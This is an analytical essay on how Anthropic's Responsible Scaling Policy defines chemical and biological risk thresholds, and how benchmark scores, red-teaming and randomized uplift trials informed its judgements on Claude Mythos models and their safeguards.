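The thresholds come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic calls the thresholds CB-1 and CB-2 in its model reports, where CB stands for "chemical and biological".

| | CB-1 | CB-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Known | New |
| User | People with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
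| What the model does | "Significantly" helps them | Replaces one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |

For CB-2, Anthropic compares the team with one that has only the best AI models of 2023. The fixed date matters because each new model might add only a little to the one before, so a company that compared each model only with its predecessor might never notice how large the combined increase had become.

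In April, the CB-2 threshold covered models that could significantly help threat actors such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Anthropic admitted then that many existing models already met this threshold if it was read very literally, because they made such teams more productive in general. Anthropic (2026) says it revised the threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". A model must now be able to replace a rare specialist, which is harder than helping a team. But the threshold is easier to reach in another respect, because the policy now counts harm comparable to COVID-19, whereas in April the harm had to be far worse.

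Neither definition includes how well the user can check the model's advice, though both depend on it. A model's VCT score is the same for someone with an undergraduate degree, who would probably miss many of its mistakes, as for a team with several PhDs, who might catch more of them.

### Ruling a capability out

A low score is evidence against a dangerous capability, because a model that cannot answer questions about a procedure can hardly guide anyone through it. A high score doesn't show whether the user could catch the model's mistakes. Before February 2026, Anthropic's reports emphasised whether each test could rule a capability threshold out or in. They now put less weight on that classification and more on an overall judgement of risk.

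An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model would significantly help beginners. Of the models that would help them, 95% beat experts on a certain test, but so do 80% of the models that would not. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds after a low score} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.05}{0.20}\approx 0.11$$

$$\text{odds after a high score} = \frac{0.3}{0.7}\times\frac{0.95}{0.80}\approx 0.51$$

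A low score cuts the chance that a model would help beginners from 30% to about 10%, while a high score raises it only to about 34%. If only 10% of the unhelpful models beat the experts, a high score would raise it to 80%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence of danger when more of the models that would not help beginners also pass the test. The Active Site trial suggests that some do, since its participants used models from the generation that had outscored virologists and completed the core tasks no more often than people without them.

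### Mythos Preview and its marks

For most of its tests, Anthropic decides in advance what result it would consider notable. The table gives the main thresholds for the biology tests of Claude Mythos Preview.

| Test | Human user | Mark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | None | 22.1%, the expert mean | 57.4% |
| Two long virology tasks | None | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.94 |
| Biological sequence design and prediction | None | Better than three-quarters of human participants | Passed |
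| Red-teaming | Specialists | Median rating of at least 2 out of 4 | 2 |
| Protocol trial | PhD-level biologists | Under 1.8 critical failures on average | 4.3 |
| Catastrophe-planning trial | PhD-level biologists | One plan both highly uplifted and credible | None |

The model also did not reach the thresholds on two automated tests. One was the DNA-design test that Anthropic now plans to retire. The other was a sequence-design test with a stricter threshold, which required the model to beat the best human participant.

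People did badly on the protocol with the model's advice, but the model did about as badly when it worked as an agent. The poor results are therefore probably due more to the difficulty of the task than to how people used the advice.

Nobody with only an undergraduate degree took part in these tests, although CB-1 concerns such people. This matters less when participants fail, because if biologists with doctorates can't write a working protocol with the model's help, people with less training probably can't either. A pass would have been harder to interpret, because the biologists might have caught the model's errors that undergraduates would miss.

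In red-teaming, Anthropic treats a median rating of 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time, as a sign of CB-1 capability. This rating also may not show that the model would help a beginner, because an expert can save time with answers that a beginner could not use safely or even understand.

Although the model missed the protocol mark, Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether the model was below CB-1, and it applied the safeguards it uses for CB-1 models. These include classifiers (programs that screen conversations for dangerous content as they happen), limits on who is exempt from the screening, and security against theft of the model. With these safeguards in place, Anthropic considered the risk from known weapons very low but not negligible.

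Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not reached CB-2, because the model was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. Anthropic separately decided not to release the model to the public, largely because of the model's hacking skills, though its policy did not require this.

### From Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2

In June Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with extra safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of those safeguards removed, went to a small number of trusted partners.

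Mythos 5 scored 0.77 on one of the long virology tasks, just below the threshold that Mythos Preview had narrowly passed. Anthropic attributed this to shorter answers that left out small steps that earn points on the rubric. A narrow miss on an automated test was no longer enough for Anthropic to relax the safeguards, so it still treated the model as CB-1. It explained that, given such strong results elsewhere, it would do so unless it had compelling evidence to the contrary.

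CB-2 was harder to judge. The strongest evidence that Mythos 5 had reached it came from an earlier run of the crop protection exercise, in which six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility, although the specialists included two world-leading experts. Graders estimated that the plans the teams wrote in 16 hours would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI tools.

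However, the model had poor strategic judgement and sometimes carried out plans even after detecting flaws in them. When it went beyond published work, participants needed their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. In the chemistry exercises, people with more expertise benefited more from the model, though those without specialist knowledge also benefited. Nobody had tested the biological designs in a laboratory, so Anthropic could not say whether they would work.

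Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 was near the CB-2 threshold but had not crossed it, and said this judgement was "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic also thought the model could materially improve an expert team's chances of developing a new weapon. It therefore gave Fable 5 new classifiers that restrict advanced biology research, without waiting for a model to cross the threshold.

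Mythos 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic again treated the model as CB-1, which it called a conservative choice, and kept the extra biology safeguards in place. One of its reasons for judging the model to be below CB-2 was its "tendency to make mistakes that require significant expertise to catch". The decision therefore depends partly on whether users can catch the mistakes, and no published trial has measured how much expertise that takes. If only a world-leading specialist could catch them, the model has not replaced that specialist, but the team in the CB-2 definition already has the people it needs if a recent PhD could catch most of them.

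In November it decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz agreed because the improvement over earlier models was modest, but asked what higher number would have met the threshold and doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance.

Anthropic's policy does not answer that question. Anthropic writes that AI is developing so quickly that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. This flexibility let Anthropic discount the 0.77 when it thought the score was misleading, but it would also let a less careful company discount an inconvenient result.

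### Objections from outside

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 in September agreed that the model was unlikely to have reached CB-2. But they objected, among other things, that the decision relied too heavily on subjective ratings from a few experts.

According to Anthropic, two experts rated the model's help with chemistry at 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it was about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, and a third rated it 0. The median was 3, but a fourth expert who also gave a 0 would have lowered it to 1.5, below the threshold of 2 that Anthropic had used in April. The trials behind such decisions can be just as small. In June, Anthropic compared seven chemists who had Mythos 5 with three who had only the internet.

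The reviewers also doubted one of the low scores. They estimated that the human participants in the sequence design test had two to ten times the model's resources. A model that does badly with limited resources might do much better with more, so its low score is weak evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability.

The reviewers were most concerned about the lack of outside assessment. Anthropic had given outsiders a near-final version of the model to examine for other risks, such as those from models acting autonomously, but disclosed no independent assessment of the chemical and biological risks. At a minimum, the reviewers wanted an outside assessor to see the unpublished data behind the decision and ask follow-up questions.

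They also wanted new automated tests, since expert panels may become too slow as models improve. Such tests would be faster and less subjective, but most would again leave out the user.

### Randomized trials alongside benchmarks

In the post for METR, Luca Righetti proposes running randomized trials like Active Site's about every six months, while companies continue to run benchmarks on each new model. The trials would help show what the benchmark scores mean for people using the models.

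Cost is not the main obstacle to running trials. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT benchmark and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, which should make it cheaper in the long run, but Righetti argues that models now beat most benchmarks within months, and that much of a benchmark's value came from showing that models could not beat it. AI companies could pool money for trials, or government institutes could run them.

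Righetti thinks the main obstacle is finding skilled staff. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year, though Righetti expects later trials to go faster. Once a trial has its participants, giving them another model is easy. But if everyone can use every model, the trial cannot show which one helped, and a separate group for each model would require more participants.

Timing is another difficulty. Companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Anthropic published its reports on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 nine weeks apart. If an eight-week trial had started on the day of the first report, researchers would have had one week to analyse the results before the second came out.

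Righetti therefore suggests that companies interpret new scores using the latest trial, rather than run a trial for every release. This works only if people keep using models much as the trial's participants did. A higher score will mean a smaller gain in what users can do than the last trial implies if they check less carefully as models improve, and may mean a larger one if they become more skilled at using models.

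Righetti gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter. If success rose from 6% without models to 21% with them, a repeat of the Active Site trial with the same number of participants would detect a statistically significant difference roughly four times out of five. It would often miss smaller gains.

### Acting early or waiting for a trial

Righetti accepts that a company might run a somewhat higher risk for a few months between trials. This may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the company can tighten the safeguards later. It can do that when the model runs only on servers it controls, but it cannot recall an open model that people have already downloaded.

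Whether to act before a trial depends on what the safeguards cost as well as on how dangerous the model is. Let p be the chance that the model would really help dangerous users, H the average monthly harm if it does, e the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent, and C their monthly cost to everyone else. Acting now is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{eH}$$

Suppose H is 50 times C and the safeguards would prevent 80% of the harm. The company should then act if p is above 2.5%, so even a score that greatly overstates the risk could justify acting. If the only effective measure were to withhold the model from everyone, at 20 times the cost, p would have to exceed 50%, and the company would need to know much more about what users could do with the model's answers.

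Nobody knows the true values, but events in 2026 suggest that the burden on legitimate users can be substantial. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, to reduce false alarms. The company continued to block work in fields such as virology and toxicology, where the same knowledge can be used for research or harm. Researchers in those fields are still blocked unless Anthropic vets them for access to a less restricted version.

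A cautious decision about a threshold also prevents less harm than planned if the company leaves the safeguards off in some places. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not cover about 133 million exchanges between its contractors and its models. Most of those exchanges presumably had nothing to do with weapons.

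Waiting does harm only if dangerous users are active in the meantime, and some may be. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the biological cases involved its Fable or Mythos models. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026), Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". That wording doesn't establish what the scientists intended. Still, scientists are likely to catch more of a model's mistakes than the novices in the CB-1 definition, so a company that waited for a trial with novices would learn little about scientists.

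Righetti recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Good classifiers probably take months to develop, and using them early gives a company time to reduce false alarms. This is a strong reason to act on scores alone when safeguards are cheap and easy to loosen, and to keep trials mainly for more expensive decisions.

Using a trial to justify removing safeguards is riskier. The Active Site trial found no significant benefit on its main measure, but its models were more than six months old when the results came out, and its participants were novices. That result would have been a poor reason to switch off the classifiers on a newer model that trained biologists could also use.
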